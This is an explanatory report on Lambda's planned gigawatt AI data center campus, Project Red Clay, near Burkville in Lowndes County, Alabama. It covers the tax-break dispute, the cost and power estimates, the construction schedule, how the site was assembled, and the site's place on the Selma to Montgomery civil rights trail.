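# Lambda's planned gigawatt AI data center in Lowndes County, Alabama

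## What Lambda announced and who is involved

Project Red Clay is a planned data center campus near Burkville, an unincorporated community in northeastern Lowndes County, Alabama. On November 4, 2026, Lambda, a San Francisco company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence, announced that it would build the campus for an estimated $33.1 billion. The site is where U.S. Highway 80 meets Alabama Highway 21. Walter (2026), in *Lowndes County Commission sued over data center tax break*, puts it about six miles southwest of Montgomery, the state capital. Gallagher (2026), in *Lambda announces $33.1 billion AI data center in Lowndes County*, reported that Lambda expects construction to begin in the first quarter of 2027 and take up to five years, and that the company has not settled the final design.

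The main news on November 4 was that Lambda would build the data center. Cloverleaf Infrastructure, the company preparing the site, had asked the county for a tax break on October 9, and the county commission granted it on October 13. Cloverleaf had still not named a buyer for the site at that point, according to Everett (2026), in *Lowndes County Commission approves 20-year tax abatement for Nvidia-backed data center*. Adrian Johnson, a district judge whose land borders the site, had complained on October 9 that the developer could not say which corporation would receive the tax break. Marketplace's *Wary of data center health impacts, some rural Alabamians are fighting back* (2026) had put the rough cost at up to $33 billion six days before Lambda's announcement.

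Lambda also forecast more than 1,000 construction jobs and more than 225 permanent ones at full scale. It promised to use water-saving cooling and to pay for all the power equipment the campus needs. All of this comes from Lambda, which said it would refine the design, timing and expected impacts as planning advances.

### Lambda and its earlier sites

AI engineers founded Lambda in 2012. The company sells hardware and rents out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to train and run most AI models. Nvidia makes most of these chips. GPUs suit AI models because they can do many simple calculations at once. They are expensive and need a lot of power and cooling, so many developers rent them. A company that makes most of its money by renting out GPUs is called an AI cloud company, or "neocloud". Its customers are usually AI developers and larger cloud companies that need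 more capacity than they have.

Lambda has announced a multibillion-dollar agreement with Microsoft. It has also reportedly signed a $35 billion contract with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026), which relayed a Reuters story. That contract concerns a data center in Texas. Lambda named no customer in the Alabama announcement, as Gallagher reported it.

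Lambda's description of itself has quickly become more ambitious. In Aligned Data Centers' *Aligned and Lambda Partner to Power Next-Generation AI Infrastructure*, a release about a site near Dallas, Lambda gave its mission as "One person, one GPU." In its release about a site in Kansas City, Missouri, Lambda called itself a builder of "gigawatt-scale AI factories", its term for data centers full of GPUs. The Kansas City site was far smaller than a gigawatt. Lambda planned to reuse a building from 2009, start with 24 megawatts (MW) and more than 10,000 GPUs, and possibly expand past 100 MW later. The Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Lambda to establish AI factory facility in Kansas City* put the first phase at more than $500 million.

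A gigawatt, or 1,000 MW, measures the power a site can draw at one moment. A campus that draws a full gigawatt for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour of energy. News From The States reported in August 2026 that the project had requested 1,500 MW from Alabama Power, enough for roughly one million homes. At that ratio, a gigawatt would supply about 670,000 homes. A gigawatt is also about 42 times the initial capacity of Lambda's Kansas City site. If Lambda installed as many GPUs per megawatt in Alabama as in Kansas City, a gigawatt would run a little over 400,000 of them. This is a rough guide at best, since newer chips tend to draw more power each, but it shows how much of Lambda's future could depend on one site. RCR Wireless' *EdgeConneX, Lambda to develop AI DCs in Chicago and Atlanta* puts the company's 2030 target at more than one million GPUs in total.

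Lambda says it uses 15 data centers in the United States, according to ServerNews' *Lambda построит гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД в Алабаме* (2026), a Russian summary of a report in the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics. The ones with public details are mostly modest in size, and Lambda is typically a tenant. In Chicago, it planned a 23 MW facility with the data center company EdgeConneX. In Vernon, California, Prime Data Centers (2025) announced that Lambda would install its equipment on Prime's campus. The Texas site behind the Anthropic contract is far larger, at roughly 350 MW, but it is also a project of another company, Hut 8, and Lambda's role is to install the Nvidia chips.

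In Alabama, Lambda would therefore take on a new role as well as a larger project. It would be responsible for a new campus on rural land, including construction and a very large power connection, work that a tenant can mostly leave to the landlord. Lambda was to be a tenant in an earlier gigawatt plan, announced in 2024 by ECL, which builds data centers and offers them as a service. ECL was to build a one-gigawatt, hydrogen-powered site near Houston with Lambda as its first tenant, though the first phase would provide only 50 MW.

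The Alabama campus is also separate from a data center that Lambda said in September 2026 it intended to build in Oklahoma, according to ServerNews. The $33.1 billion estimate covers Alabama alone.

Lambda had reorganized its leadership in May 2026 with large projects in mind. Michel Combes, whom Lambda described as a "global infrastructure operator", became chief executive, and John Donovan, a former head of AT&T, became chairman of the board. Stephen Balaban, a co-founder, became chief technology officer. Combes and Balaban spoke for the company in the Alabama announcement.

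### The other parties

Cloverleaf Infrastructure is the site developer. It buys or secures land, arranges a power connection with the utility and then sells the prepared site to a company that will build and run the data center. Yellowhammer News' *An 800-acre data center is being quietly pushed in Lowndes County*, an early account of the project, described Cloverleaf as a two-year-old firm with $300 million from private equity investors and other sites in Wisconsin and Georgia. Johnson's main concern was that any agreement neighbors reached with Cloverleaf might not bind the buyer.

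Cloverleaf points to the development agreement, the contract approved in October 2026 that sets the developer's obligations to the county. Cloverleaf says the agreement's standards, on matters such as noise and water use, are legally binding and carry over to whoever operates the campus. They would therefore apply to Lambda, which was not known to be the operator until November.

Nvidia, the chipmaker, is a backer of Lambda and announced a minority investment in Cloverleaf in August 2026. It therefore has an interest in both the preparation of the site and the company that would operate it. It would probably also benefit from the sale of much of the equipment inside, since Lambda's business runs largely on Nvidia's chips. Headlines have called the campus "Nvidia-backed", but Nvidia is not building it.

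Alabama Power would supply the electricity if regulators approve. Its existing customers, the ratepayers, cover its approved costs through their bills, so they have a stake in who pays for any new lines and power plants. Lambda says it will pay the full cost of the power and grid equipment the campus needs by committing money up front.

A commission of five elected members governs Lowndes County. It has less direct power over the project than the arguments at its meetings might suggest. Robert Harris, then a commissioner, said in May 2026 that the commission could not vote to keep the data center out and that its only vote was on tax abatements. A tax abatement excuses a company from part of its taxes for a set number of years. The abatement for Project Red Clay runs for 20 years. Johnson said the request covers half of the taxes on construction and half of the ad valorem tax, a yearly tax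 on the assessed value of property, including buildings and equipment.

The economic development commission, which recruits business to the county, is separate from the elected county commission. Its chairman, Thomas Ellis, has been one of the project's most visible local supporters. The development commission recommended the agreements to the county commission on October 9. In late November the county commission removed all of the development commission's funding from the 2026-27 budget, according to *Lowndes County Commission tables support for Project Red Clay* (Everett, 2026).

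Opposition comes mainly from people who live near the site. Before the October vote, residents petitioned the county commission for details of the project, according to NRDC's *Lowndes County, Alabama Residents Call for Accountability and Transparency*. NRDC, the Natural Resources Defense Council, is a national environmental group. It is not a neutral source because it and the Southern Environmental Law Center represent the plaintiffs in one of two lawsuits over the tax break. The plaintiffs are the Alabama Rivers Alliance and Protect Lowndes County, a local group to which Johnson belongs.

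### The county

Lowndes County is rural, poor and majority-Black, with about ten thousand people by Johnson's count. Lambda's estimate comes to roughly $3.3 million per resident. Johnson thinks four or five hundred people live within two or three miles of the site.

The county belongs to the Black Belt, a region named for its dark, fertile soil, whose economy once depended on plantations and sharecropping. Bethune and Baratta (2026), in *‘I Know I Couldn’t Live Here’*, describe a decades-long raw sewage crisis there that a United Nations representative came to investigate. Highway 80, which passes the site, is the road civil rights marchers took from Selma to Montgomery in 1965. Federal officials fined a plastics plant on the same highway after finding cancer-causing emissions. Its owner, SABIC, is due to close the plant in February 2027, about when Lambda hopes to start building.

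This history gives residents reason to distrust a large industrial neighbor, but it also gives the county reason to want the project's money. The project's backers have begun to spend some on wastewater, the county's best-known problem. On November 30, Blevins (2026) reported in *Project Red Clay awards $500,000 to help Lowndes County homeowners* that they had made a first grant for septic systems, half of a planned $1 million wastewater program.

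Georgia also has a Lowndes County with a data center dispute. Valdosta Today's *Lowndes County to Consider Data Center Moratorium* (2026) is about the Georgia county, and a moratorium there would not apply to Project Red Clay.

### What has to happen before the campus can run

A campus of this kind needs more than a builder and a site. At the end of November 2026 the necessary steps stood as follows:

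1. Land: Cloverleaf has readied a site for development, though published figures for its size run from about 800 to 2,200 acres.
2. County agreement: the county commission approved the development agreement and the tax abatement on October 13, by three votes to two.
3. Lasting approval: this is in doubt, because two lawsuits ask a judge to throw out the October decision and the majority that made it is gone. The new majority has not voted to undo it; the commission next meets on December 14.
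4. Electricity: Alabama Power is to supply the campus, but the arrangement still needs regulatory approval.
5. Water: Lambda promises closed-loop cooling, which circulates the same liquid repeatedly instead of evaporating fresh water all the time. It also says it will work with the community to return at least as much water as the campus uses.
6. Money: Lambda has given an estimate of the investment, but the announcement, as Gallagher reported it, identified no lender.
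7. Construction: work is due to start in early 2027, and ServerNews gives the last quarter of 2028 for the first facilities to open.

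## How large the campus would be, what it would cost and when it would open

Most public information about the physical campus comes from Cloverleaf's plans, which predate Lambda's announcement. Lambda announced a total investment and a timetable but, according to Gallagher's report, did not give the number of buildings or a power figure. The design below is Cloverleaf's, and Lambda may still change it.

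### The buildings and their power

Inside Climate News' *On the Historic Route From Selma to Montgomery, an AI Cloud Looms* gives the fullest description of the campus, drawn from company plans its reporter obtained. The plans show four data center buildings of 720,000 square feet each, a 100,000-square-foot warehouse and a 30,000-square-foot office, for a total of about 3 million square feet. Cleanview, which tracks power and data center projects, lists 2.88 million square feet, which matches the area of the four data center buildings alone.

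Each building would be about as large as the data center Meta announced for Montgomery in 2024, which Area Development's *Meta Platforms Plans Montgomery, Alabama, Data Center Operations* (2024) put at 715,000 square feet. NRDC likewise describes the campus as about four times the size of Meta's facility, which is 12 miles away.

If the buildings have one story, they would cover about 69 acres, less than a tenth of an 800-acre site. Substations, backup generators, roads, drainage ponds and empty buffers would take up some of the rest. Cloverleaf's plans put the site at around 800 acres. In July, *Mystery data center could receive 30-year tax break* (Blevins, 2026) reported that the company had assembled more than 800 acres. By October, Everett put the figure at more than 1,000, so Cloverleaf may have added land in between. Adrian Johnson, the judge who lives next to the site, told Yellowhammer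 News in April that the company also wanted an adjoining property of 700 acres, though he doubted that its owner was interested. The four buildings would fit on 800 or 1,000 acres, but the difference matters more to the neighbors, because the extra land could be used for a wider buffer or more buildings.

Most descriptions from before November put the campus's power demand at the 1,500 MW (1.5 GW) that Cloverleaf requested, although a company spokesperson told Inside Climate News that the expected demand was not final. After Lambda's announcement, ServerNews gave the planned capacity as 1 GW, with the potential to grow to 1.5 GW, which suggests that the earlier figure is the campus's maximum.

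Each of the four buildings would draw 250 MW if the campus used 1 GW, or 375 MW if it used 1.5 GW. That is about 350 or 520 watts per square foot. Cloverleaf's own campus in Monroe County, Georgia, is less dense, at about 270 watts per square foot. New Project Media's *Cloverleaf Infrastructure proposes 300-acre expansion of 1.12 GW data center campus* lists up to 12 buildings there, totaling 4.2 million square feet. Other developers plan to put even more power into each building. OpenAI's planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, would have 3.2 GW in four buildings, according to w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026). The Alabama design is therefore ambitious but not strange for an AI campus, and Lambda could probably raise the power later by installing denser equipment in the same four buildings.

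It is uncertain how much of this design will be kept. Before November, Cloverleaf's representatives said the future operator would decide many of the final specifications, Blevins reported. Lambda, now the operator, has yet to settle where the buildings will go and plans to decide using sight-line modeling, which shows what neighbors would see from their land.

The expansion from 1 GW to 1.5 GW is the least certain part, since it depends on customers wanting more capacity years from now. Microsoft recently did not use its option to expand a multibillion-dollar lease of a data center from Nscale, another AI cloud company, according to a November headline in ServerNews. An AI cloud company can include such an option in its plans, but the extra capacity has no tenant until the customer signs. Lambda has not named a customer for even the first gigawatt in Alabama.

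### Three figures for the investment

Reports have put the cost of Project Red Clay at $1.5 billion, $16 billion and $33.1 billion. These figures measure different things, and none is a binding commitment to spend a fixed amount.

The $1.5 billion figure comes from Cloverleaf. *Lowndes County residents demand transparency in hyperscale data center development* (Alabama Reflector, 2026) reported an August statement in which the project's developers estimated the cost at $1.5 billion or more "in the development stage". The statement as reported did not define that stage, but Cloverleaf prepares sites and sells them, so it probably means the work before the operator installs its computers. Bethune and Baratta later gave $1.5 billion as the cost of the whole facility, which cannot be right if Cloverleaf's tax forecast is anywhere near correct. In October the company projected that local tax revenue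 would average $124 million a year, even with the tax abatement. That is more than 8% of $1.5 billion, far above what local taxes on a business property normally come to.

The $16 billion figure is a target in the development agreement. ServerNews, citing documents that Cloverleaf published, reported that the company would make "commercially reasonable" efforts to invest at least $16 billion within seven years of the start of operation. In American contracts, this phrase usually means that a company must make a real attempt but need not act against its own business interests, though courts differ on how much effort it requires. If demand for computing fell or lenders backed out, the company could argue that spending less was reasonable, and the county would have to show otherwise.

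The deadline is also loose, because it depends on when the campus opens. If operation starts in the fourth quarter of 2028, the seven years end in late 2035, but a later opening would push the deadline back. The $16 billion target is less than half of Lambda's $33.1 billion estimate, so a campus about half the announced size could meet it. Replacement chips might also count toward the target, depending on how the agreement defines investment.

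Lambda's $33.1 billion figure is an estimate. Gallagher applied it to this campus, while the ServerNews headline described it as total investment in the state. Both very likely refer to the same spending, since none of the coverage mentions another Lambda project in Alabama.

The number also seems to be older than Lambda's public role, since Marketplace published nearly the same one before the announcement. In October, Cloverleaf forecast about $2.85 billion in local tax revenue over 20 years. The forecast that accompanied Lambda's announcement in November was $2.8 billion through 2049. Property taxes depend on what a property is worth, and the forecasts are so similar that both companies seem to have worked from about the same total cost. Lambda may have adopted Cloverleaf's estimate, or Cloverleaf may have been using Lambda's before it could name its buyer, but in both cases the estimate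 came before a final design.

Such totals can change a lot. In Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, the state's economic development secretary described Meta's new commitment as a fivefold expansion of the original. Meta could raise its total because it is one of the richest companies in the world. It is at least as easy to imagine Lambda's total falling as rising.

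### Whether the estimate includes the chips

When governments and companies announce data center investments, some count only the buildings and their power and cooling systems, while others also include the computers. *Compass Datacenters project generates $10 billion investment in Lauderdale County* (Mississippi Governor's Office, 2025) makes clear that the $10 billion includes the future tenants' equipment. Gallagher's report on Lambda's announcement doesn't explain whether its figure includes the computers, but the size of the figure is a good indication.

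Meta's Montgomery building was to cost $800 million, or about $1,100 per square foot. The South Carolina Governor's Office (2025) announced that the developer Cielo would build a four-building campus in Cherokee County for about $2.1 billion, or $1,300 per square foot. At those rates, all 3 million square feet of Project Red Clay would cost between $3.4 billion and $4 billion. Lambda's estimate works out to $11,000 per square foot.

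Floor area alone is a poor guide to cost because AI buildings need more power and cooling equipment than ordinary ones, but figures per gigawatt lead to the same conclusion. *Governor Glenn Youngkin Announces CleanArc Data Centers Invests $3 Billion*, from the Virginia governor's office, describes a campus with nearly a gigawatt of capacity, and $3 billion is far too little to fill it with AI chips. ECL expected to spend about $450 million on the first 50 MW of its site near Houston, or $9 billion per gigawatt. Even if the Alabama buildings and their power systems cost that much, about $24 billion of Lambda's estimate would remain. The only plausible use for most of that money is computing equipment, so the estimate almost certainly includes chips.

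### From a gigawatt to chips

Whether $33.1 billion is enough depends on how many chips a gigawatt can run. Not all of the power reaches them. Cooling takes some, and more is lost as heat when equipment converts the grid's high voltage to the low voltage that chips use. Suppose these take a fifth of the total, leaving 800 MW for computing. Data centers install Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs in racks, cabinets that hold 72 of them along with ordinary processors and networking equipment. One such rack draws roughly 140 kilowatts. The calculation is then:

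- 800,000 kilowatts ÷ 140 kilowatts per rack ≈ 5,700 racks
- 5,700 racks × 72 GPUs per rack ≈ 410,000 GPUs

This agrees with the rough figure of a little over 400,000 GPUs based on Lambda's Kansas City site. That site also uses Blackwell Ultra GPUs, according to TechIntelPro's *Lambda to build 24MW AI factory in Kansas City with 10000 GPUs*, so the two figures are comparable.

The number of GPUs could change considerably for two reasons. First, some companies state a data center's capacity as the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and electrical losses. If Lambda does this, the campus would hold about 510,000 of these GPUs and draw more than a gigawatt from the grid. Second, Lambda would be filling the first buildings in 2028, when Nvidia will be selling newer models. If each new GPU needed twice the power, the campus would hold half as many, though each should do far more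 work. The power supply is the better measure of the campus's size because it stays the same from one generation of chips to the next.

### Whether $33.1 billion is enough

Public figures for the cost per gigawatt vary widely, largely because of the chips. Area Development's *Lambda Plans Kansas City Missouri, AI Operations* (2025) puts Lambda's Kansas City project at about $500 million. That is about $50,000 per GPU and $21 billion per gigawatt. These figures are low for a new campus because the Kansas City building already existed and the project's total cost may have been higher.

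Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a much higher figure. He told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt AI data center costs about $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. That leaves $15 billion to $25 billion for the land, buildings, power, cooling and everything else. Huang benefits from making Nvidia's market look large, but he also knows what his customers pay.

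| Project | Investment | Capacity | Cost per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's estimate for a complete AI data center | $50–60 billion | 1 GW | $50–60 billion |
| Project Red Clay as planned | $33.1 billion | 1 GW | $33 billion |
| Project Red Clay if expanded for the same sum | $33.1 billion | 1.5 GW | $22 billion |
| Lambda in Kansas City, reused building | About $500 million | 24 MW | $21 billion |
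| ECL near Houston, first phase | About $450 million | 50 MW | $9 billion |
| OpenAI in Georgia, county's valuation | $20 billion | 3.2 GW | $6 billion |
| CleanArc in Virginia | $3 billion | Nearly 1 GW | $3 billion |

Lambda's $33.1 billion estimate is probably too low to build and fully equip the campus, though it is far more than the campus would cost without equipment. That sum would build and equip 550 to 660 MW at Huang's prices, or about 1.6 GW at the Kansas City rate.

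Lambda's figure may be lower than Huang's because Lambda expects lower prices or because its estimate covers only part of the gigawatt. Lambda may also be counting only some of the chips, perhaps because a customer would bring its own or another company would own them and lease them to Lambda. Chips owned by another company would still be taxable property in Lowndes County, unless the owner had an exemption, but chips that were never installed would produce no tax revenue.

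The $33.1 billion estimate probably covers the initial construction and equipment but not replacement chips. Operators usually expect to use AI chips for about five or six years before newer ones make them uneconomic. Chips that Lambda installed in late 2028 would be due for replacement around 2034, and again around 2040 and 2046, all before the tax forecast ends in 2049. Each round could cost tens of billions of dollars for a full campus, so if the estimate included replacements, the first set of equipment would have to be much smaller than a gigawatt. Later purchases would probably depend on how well the business does. Because used chips lose value quickly, the county's income from the yearly property tax depends partly on those purchases.

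### The schedule

Lambda plans to start work in early 2027 and take up to five years, which would put completion in early 2032 at the latest. Cloverleaf gave the same starting date in October. If the first buildings open in the fourth quarter of 2028, as ServerNews reported, Lambda would have 18 to 24 months to get them ready.

Announced dates for other campuses suggest that Project Red Clay's schedule, about two years from announcement to first operations, is quick but possible. Meta planned to take about two and a half years, from May 2024 to the end of 2026, to open a single building of similar size in Montgomery. Cielo expects three and a half years between its announcement and first operations in South Carolina. Cloverleaf has a head start because it was assembling the land months before Lambda's announcement, but each building would need several hundred megawatts of power.

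OpenAI's Georgia project is the closest to Lambda's in date and type. OpenAI says in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) that Georgia Power will deliver the project's 3.2 GW in phases between 2028 and 2032, nearly the same years as Lambda's plan. Compass allowed eight years for its eight buildings in Mississippi. These plans may slip too. In Abilene, Texas, the well-funded developer Crusoe broke ground on a campus in June 2024, and OpenAI was using the first building by September 2025.

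Lambda's own record is less helpful. Its Kansas City project was to go from announcement to operation within months, but only because the building already existed. It also had a single customer for the entire system, under a multiyear agreement. Near Houston, ECL promised its first phase for the summer of 2025, less than a year after announcing it, but that phase was only a twentieth of the planned total. The first part of the Alabama campus to open could also be a small fraction of the planned gigawatt.

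A late power connection is the most common cause of serious delay for a campus of this size. The buildings are large but simple, and a contractor can put up several at once. Substations, transmission lines and the permits for them take longer. Johnson believes that Cloverleaf chose the site because a transmission line crosses it. That shortens the distance to the grid, but the line may not have a gigawatt to spare. Large transformers and high-voltage switches can take years to arrive, so a company aiming for late 2028 would need to order them by about the time it starts building. A shortage of skilled electricians is another cause of delay, especially when Meta and others are building in the same region.

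The two lawsuits could also delay the start of Project Red Clay, even if they fail, because lenders may not want to commit money while a judge could still void the tax break. The unfinished design could cause delay too. Lambda can clear and level the land without final drawings, but it cannot order much of the electrical and cooling equipment until it knows what the buildings will contain.

### How to check progress

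The public will have fewer documents about the project than in many other places. Lowndes County has no planning or zoning authority, according to Alabama Reflector, so Cloverleaf did not need the county's permission to use farmland for a data center. In Monroe County, Georgia, public filings from a rezoning gave the number of buildings and the power for each. The Lowndes County commission voted unanimously in August to support a law that would give it zoning powers, but it does not have them yet.

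The county has not provided much information either. At the same August meeting, commissioners told residents they had nothing to share about the project. In late November the commission set aside a resolution that would have established regular communication with Cloverleaf and Lambda, Everett reported. Residents had asked for an online dashboard with the project's data, which would have provided much of the information that has to be pieced together below.

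State permits are the best place to start. A developer in Alabama needs a stormwater permit from the state's environmental agency before disturbing more than an acre of land, and a large group of diesel backup generators would normally need an air permit from the same agency. An application for the generators would be especially informative, because their number and size indicate how much computing the company intends to install. The records may be under the name Cloverleaf, Lambda or Sandstone Cliffs DevCo, a company Cloverleaf set up to run the early phases.

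Anyone can follow construction in free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which photograph the area every few days. A one-story building of 720,000 square feet would cover about 670 pixels, enough to show the clearing of the land, the foundations and the roof. Commercial satellite images show smaller objects such as transformers, generators and cooling units. The research group Epoch AI uses these images and permits to track the largest AI data centers, and estimates their power from the visible cooling equipment.

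Equipment orders are harder to observe, but a supplier may announce a large contract, and Lambda would have to disclose major purchase commitments if it went public, which ServerNews says it intends to do soon. Cloverleaf's donations could also indicate progress. The company has pledged $10 million to the community and tied $9 million of that to project milestones, so later payments should mean that the project has reached them.

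A ground-breaking ceremony is a weak sign because it costs almost nothing. Clearing the land costs more, but a site developer might do it anyway to make the property easier to sell. A substation with transformers in place is a much stronger sign, because it is expensive, requires the utility's cooperation and has little use without a large customer.

To open the first building in the fourth quarter of 2028, Lambda would probably need its stormwater permit and cleared land by the spring of 2027, and steel frames and substation foundations by the end of that year. Transformers and cooling units should be on site by the summer of 2028. If the site is still bare at the end of 2027, a 2028 opening is very unlikely.

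## Assembling the land beside the Selma to Montgomery trail

Cloverleaf spent months assembling the Project Red Clay site before most of the neighbors had heard of the project. It then defended the project for months without naming the company that would use the site. The land lies along the route of the Selma to Montgomery civil rights march.

### How a site developer works

Cloverleaf was founded in February 2024. Co-founder Brian Janous, who had run energy strategy at Microsoft, said he started it after seeing that utilities could not keep up with AI's demand for power, according to WPR's *Port Washington council OKs annexation deal for data center*. That July, Cloverleaf Infrastructure (2024) announced more than $300 million in commitments from two private equity firms, NGP and Sandbrook Capital, and from its own managers. Its chief executive, David Berry, had co-founded two companies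 that developed clean energy and transmission projects. In that business, much as in Cloverleaf's, a small company secures land and a grid connection, then often sells the project to a larger one that can afford to build it.

A site developer looks first for land near high-voltage lines, because power is harder to obtain than land. It then buys the land or pays for options, which give it the right to buy at an agreed price before a deadline. If no operator appears, a developer holding options loses only the fee. The developer also asks the utility for a large amount of power and negotiates permits and taxes with local government. Finally, it passes the site to an operator, which pays to avoid years of preparation.

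Cloverleaf's project in Port Washington, Wisconsin, has gone through all these steps. Cloverleaf made private deals with landowners for a 1,900-acre site while the local utility committed to adding capacity. An agreement between the city and the surrounding town blocked annexation of the land until 2026, so Cloverleaf got the two governments to move the date up. It could then offer the site to operators, and Vantage Data Centers took over in 2025. BizTimes reported that Cloverleaf had secured "land and power contracts" and that Vantage bought nearly 1,000 acres directly from private owners for $50.6 million, so Cloverleaf had probably controlled much of the land through options or similar contracts without owning it.

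The plan shrank after the handover, so residents who had studied the first version had outdated information. Cloverleaf and city officials had discussed as much as 3.5 GW, and a city concept plan showed 11 data center buildings. Vantage's agreement with the city was for four buildings and 1.3 GW, according to The Daily Reporter (2025). Vantage may add more later.

Land is a small part of the cost of such a campus. Developers spent at least $125 million on 1,500 acres or more in Port Washington (Wisconsin Watch, 2026), or up to about $83,000 an acre. At that price, which is far above the norm for rural Alabama, 1,000 acres in Lowndes County would cost $83 million. This is about 0.25% of Lambda's $33.1 billion estimate, but more than a quarter of the $300 million that Cloverleaf raised in 2024. A site developer therefore has good reason to keep land prices down until it finds a buyer.

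### What Lambda took over

The terms between Cloverleaf and Lambda do not appear to be public. Gallagher reported that Cloverleaf had "readied the site" and that Lambda would build the campus, but gave no price and did not say whether Lambda had bought the land. Cloverleaf is still involved. It is funding the $10 million pledged to the community with Lambda, and the resolution that commissioners set aside in late November still listed Cloverleaf as the developer and Lambda as the operator, as Everett reported.

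Lambda may have bought the land outright, or it may have bought Sandstone Cliffs DevCo, Cloverleaf's subsidiary for the project, along with any contracts and permits that company holds. It may instead have agreed to buy only if certain conditions are met, such as approval of the power supply. A conditional agreement would matter most to the county, because Lambda could withdraw fairly cheaply and leave Cloverleaf to look for another operator.

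A deed to Lambda in the county probate office's land records would show a purchase, and the papers filed with an Alabama deed usually give the price. The absence of a deed would not rule out a sale, because selling the subsidiary that owns the land would leave the owner's name unchanged.

The terms also affect the promises Cloverleaf made to residents. Danielle Decatur, a Cloverleaf vice president, told Inside Climate News in June that "anything we say publicly" would be enforceable, through contracts with the operator or agreements with local governments. Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so the county could do little if a promise appeared only in the contract between Cloverleaf and Lambda and both companies ignored it. The county can enforce a promise in its own development agreement if that agreement binds Lambda and survives the lawsuits, but residents would then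 depend on the commission's willingness to act.

Other communities have faced the same problem. Ben Donajkowski, a Port Washington resident, told his city council, "Cloverleaf can promise the moon before they turn around and sell it." According to *Community Questions Prairie Horizon Data Campus* (2026), a set of answers about a project in Pottawatomie County, Kansas, the county should not rely only on the identity of the first applicant, and commitments should be enforceable against successors and future owners.

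### Why the operator stayed unnamed

Cloverleaf said it had no operator to name. Decatur said in June that the company was still negotiating and that "you can't really talk about something if it's not real yet." In August the company told Alabama Reflector that it would not reveal the operator because the agreement was not final.

This may have been true, but it was incomplete. Lambda's announcement came 22 days after the commission approved the tax break. Companies don't usually arrange a project of this size in three weeks, so Cloverleaf and Lambda were very probably in talks when the commissioners voted.

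An operator wants approvals in place before it commits, but residents want to know who the operator is before their government approves anything. Port Washington found a compromise. Its attorney said publicly that the annexation would go ahead only if Cloverleaf found a buyer and the city then agreed to terms with that buyer, so the city could still refuse once it knew the name. In Lowndes County, Commissioner Dickson Farrior proposed limiting any tax abatement to the eventual owner-operator. The proposal failed 3-2 in July, Blevins reported.

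Secrecy also helps a developer buy land for less. In Port Washington, Curtiss Smith sold his four-acre property for $895,000, about three and a half times its estimated market value, then learned that some neighbors had done better. One family's farmland sold for 17 times its estimated value. Another seller, Ryan Nowak, told Wisconsin Watch that before hiring an attorney he signed documents barring him from discussing offers with his neighbors. It is unclear whether landowners in Lowndes County signed anything similar. Secrecy also keeps rival developers away from a good site and lets a developer bargain with several operators at once. An operator that decides against the site avoids being named in a public fight.

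Residents lose time to organize and the chance to research the company they will live beside. In October, Adrian Johnson assumed that the tax break was for "one of the wealthiest corporations in the world", Everett reported. This was reasonable, since Meta and Google are typical customers for such sites, but the operator turned out to be Lambda, which is far smaller and will need a great deal of outside funding. The residents had prepared to argue that a giant company could afford its taxes. Whether Lambda can afford to finish the campus is at least as important a question, and nobody could ask the company before the vote.

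The secrecy also hurt Cloverleaf. Ann Burgwin Faulkner, a leading opponent, told its representatives at an open house in June that residents should have heard about the project from them first. Dozens of people there wore shirts quoting a 2025 email in which a Cloverleaf manager, Michael Evans, told officials in Michigan that the company "will not work in communities where this type of development is unwelcome". Evans attended but referred questions about the shirts to the company's public relations team.

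### Why the county could not refuse

Like most Alabama counties, Lowndes County has no zoning power, so its officials could not turn the project down. Burkville has no city government that could have done so instead. The vote on the tax break therefore became the closest thing to a vote on the project itself.

Lowndes County lacks zoning power because Alabama's constitution severely limits what counties may do. News From The States reported that giving counties more power could require a constitutional amendment, which might take years. A few counties, including Baldwin and Shelby, already have zoning under laws the legislature passed for them individually, so a similar law for Lowndes County might be quicker.

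Counties in Texas and West Virginia also lack zoning power over data centers, according to the National Association of Counties' *County leaders push for a voice in data center regulation authority* (2026). West Virginia took that power away from its counties in 2025. Experts told The Texas Tribune (2026) that developers increasingly choose rural, unincorporated areas because it is easier to build there. The transmission line may well have drawn Cloverleaf to Burkville, as Johnson believes, but the lack of zoning would also have made the site more attractive.

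In August 2026 the Association of County Commissions of Alabama, which represents all 67 commissions, voted unanimously to oppose zoning authority that covers a single industry, such as data centers. It called instead for a "more comprehensive approach" to growth in unincorporated areas, according to Alabama Daily News' *New resolution says county commissions don’t want specific power*. Sonny Brasfield, the association's director, said that authority over one industry would raise practical and constitutional concerns. The Lowndes County commission's own resolution that month, which favored general planning and zoning powers, is consistent with this position. However, general zoning is probably harder to pass than authority over data centers alone, because it would also restrict farmers and other landowners who don't object to data centers.

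Any bill is likely to come too late to stop Project Red Clay. The legislature's next regular session begins in March 2027, and Lambda may already be building by then. New zoning rules usually exempt construction already under way. They could still limit a later expansion onto neighboring land, or a second data center.

### The campsite and the highway

The site is about half a mile from the Robert Gardner Farm, where marchers on their way from Selma to Montgomery camped on the night of March 23, 1965. They were demanding the right to vote, and when the march began, not one Black resident of Lowndes County was registered. Gardner, a Black farmer, let them use his land. *Our history has always been priced cheap* (Everett, 2026), drawing on the National Park Service's history, recounts that white neighbors tried to bribe the family to turn the marchers away, then threatened the family, and that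 someone cut the farm's phone and power lines. The marchers arrived soaked after a day of rain. Volunteers spread hay over the mud, and students from Tuskegee Institute brought dinner.

Bethune and Baratta put the site less than a mile from the farm, while Inside Climate News puts it just over a mile away. Both can be right, since an 800-acre square is about 1.1 miles across. A farm half a mile from the edge would be just over a mile from the center.

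Inside Climate News describes the site as directly along a section of U.S. 80 that is part of the Selma to Montgomery National Historic Trail. In 2022 the state renamed the Lowndes County part of the road for Bob Mants, a civil rights organizer from the county. His widow, Joann, and daughter, Katanga, wrote to the commissioners to oppose the project. They called the county "sacred ground in the history of this nation" and said that poor, rural places like it too often become "sacrifice zones" for polluting industry.

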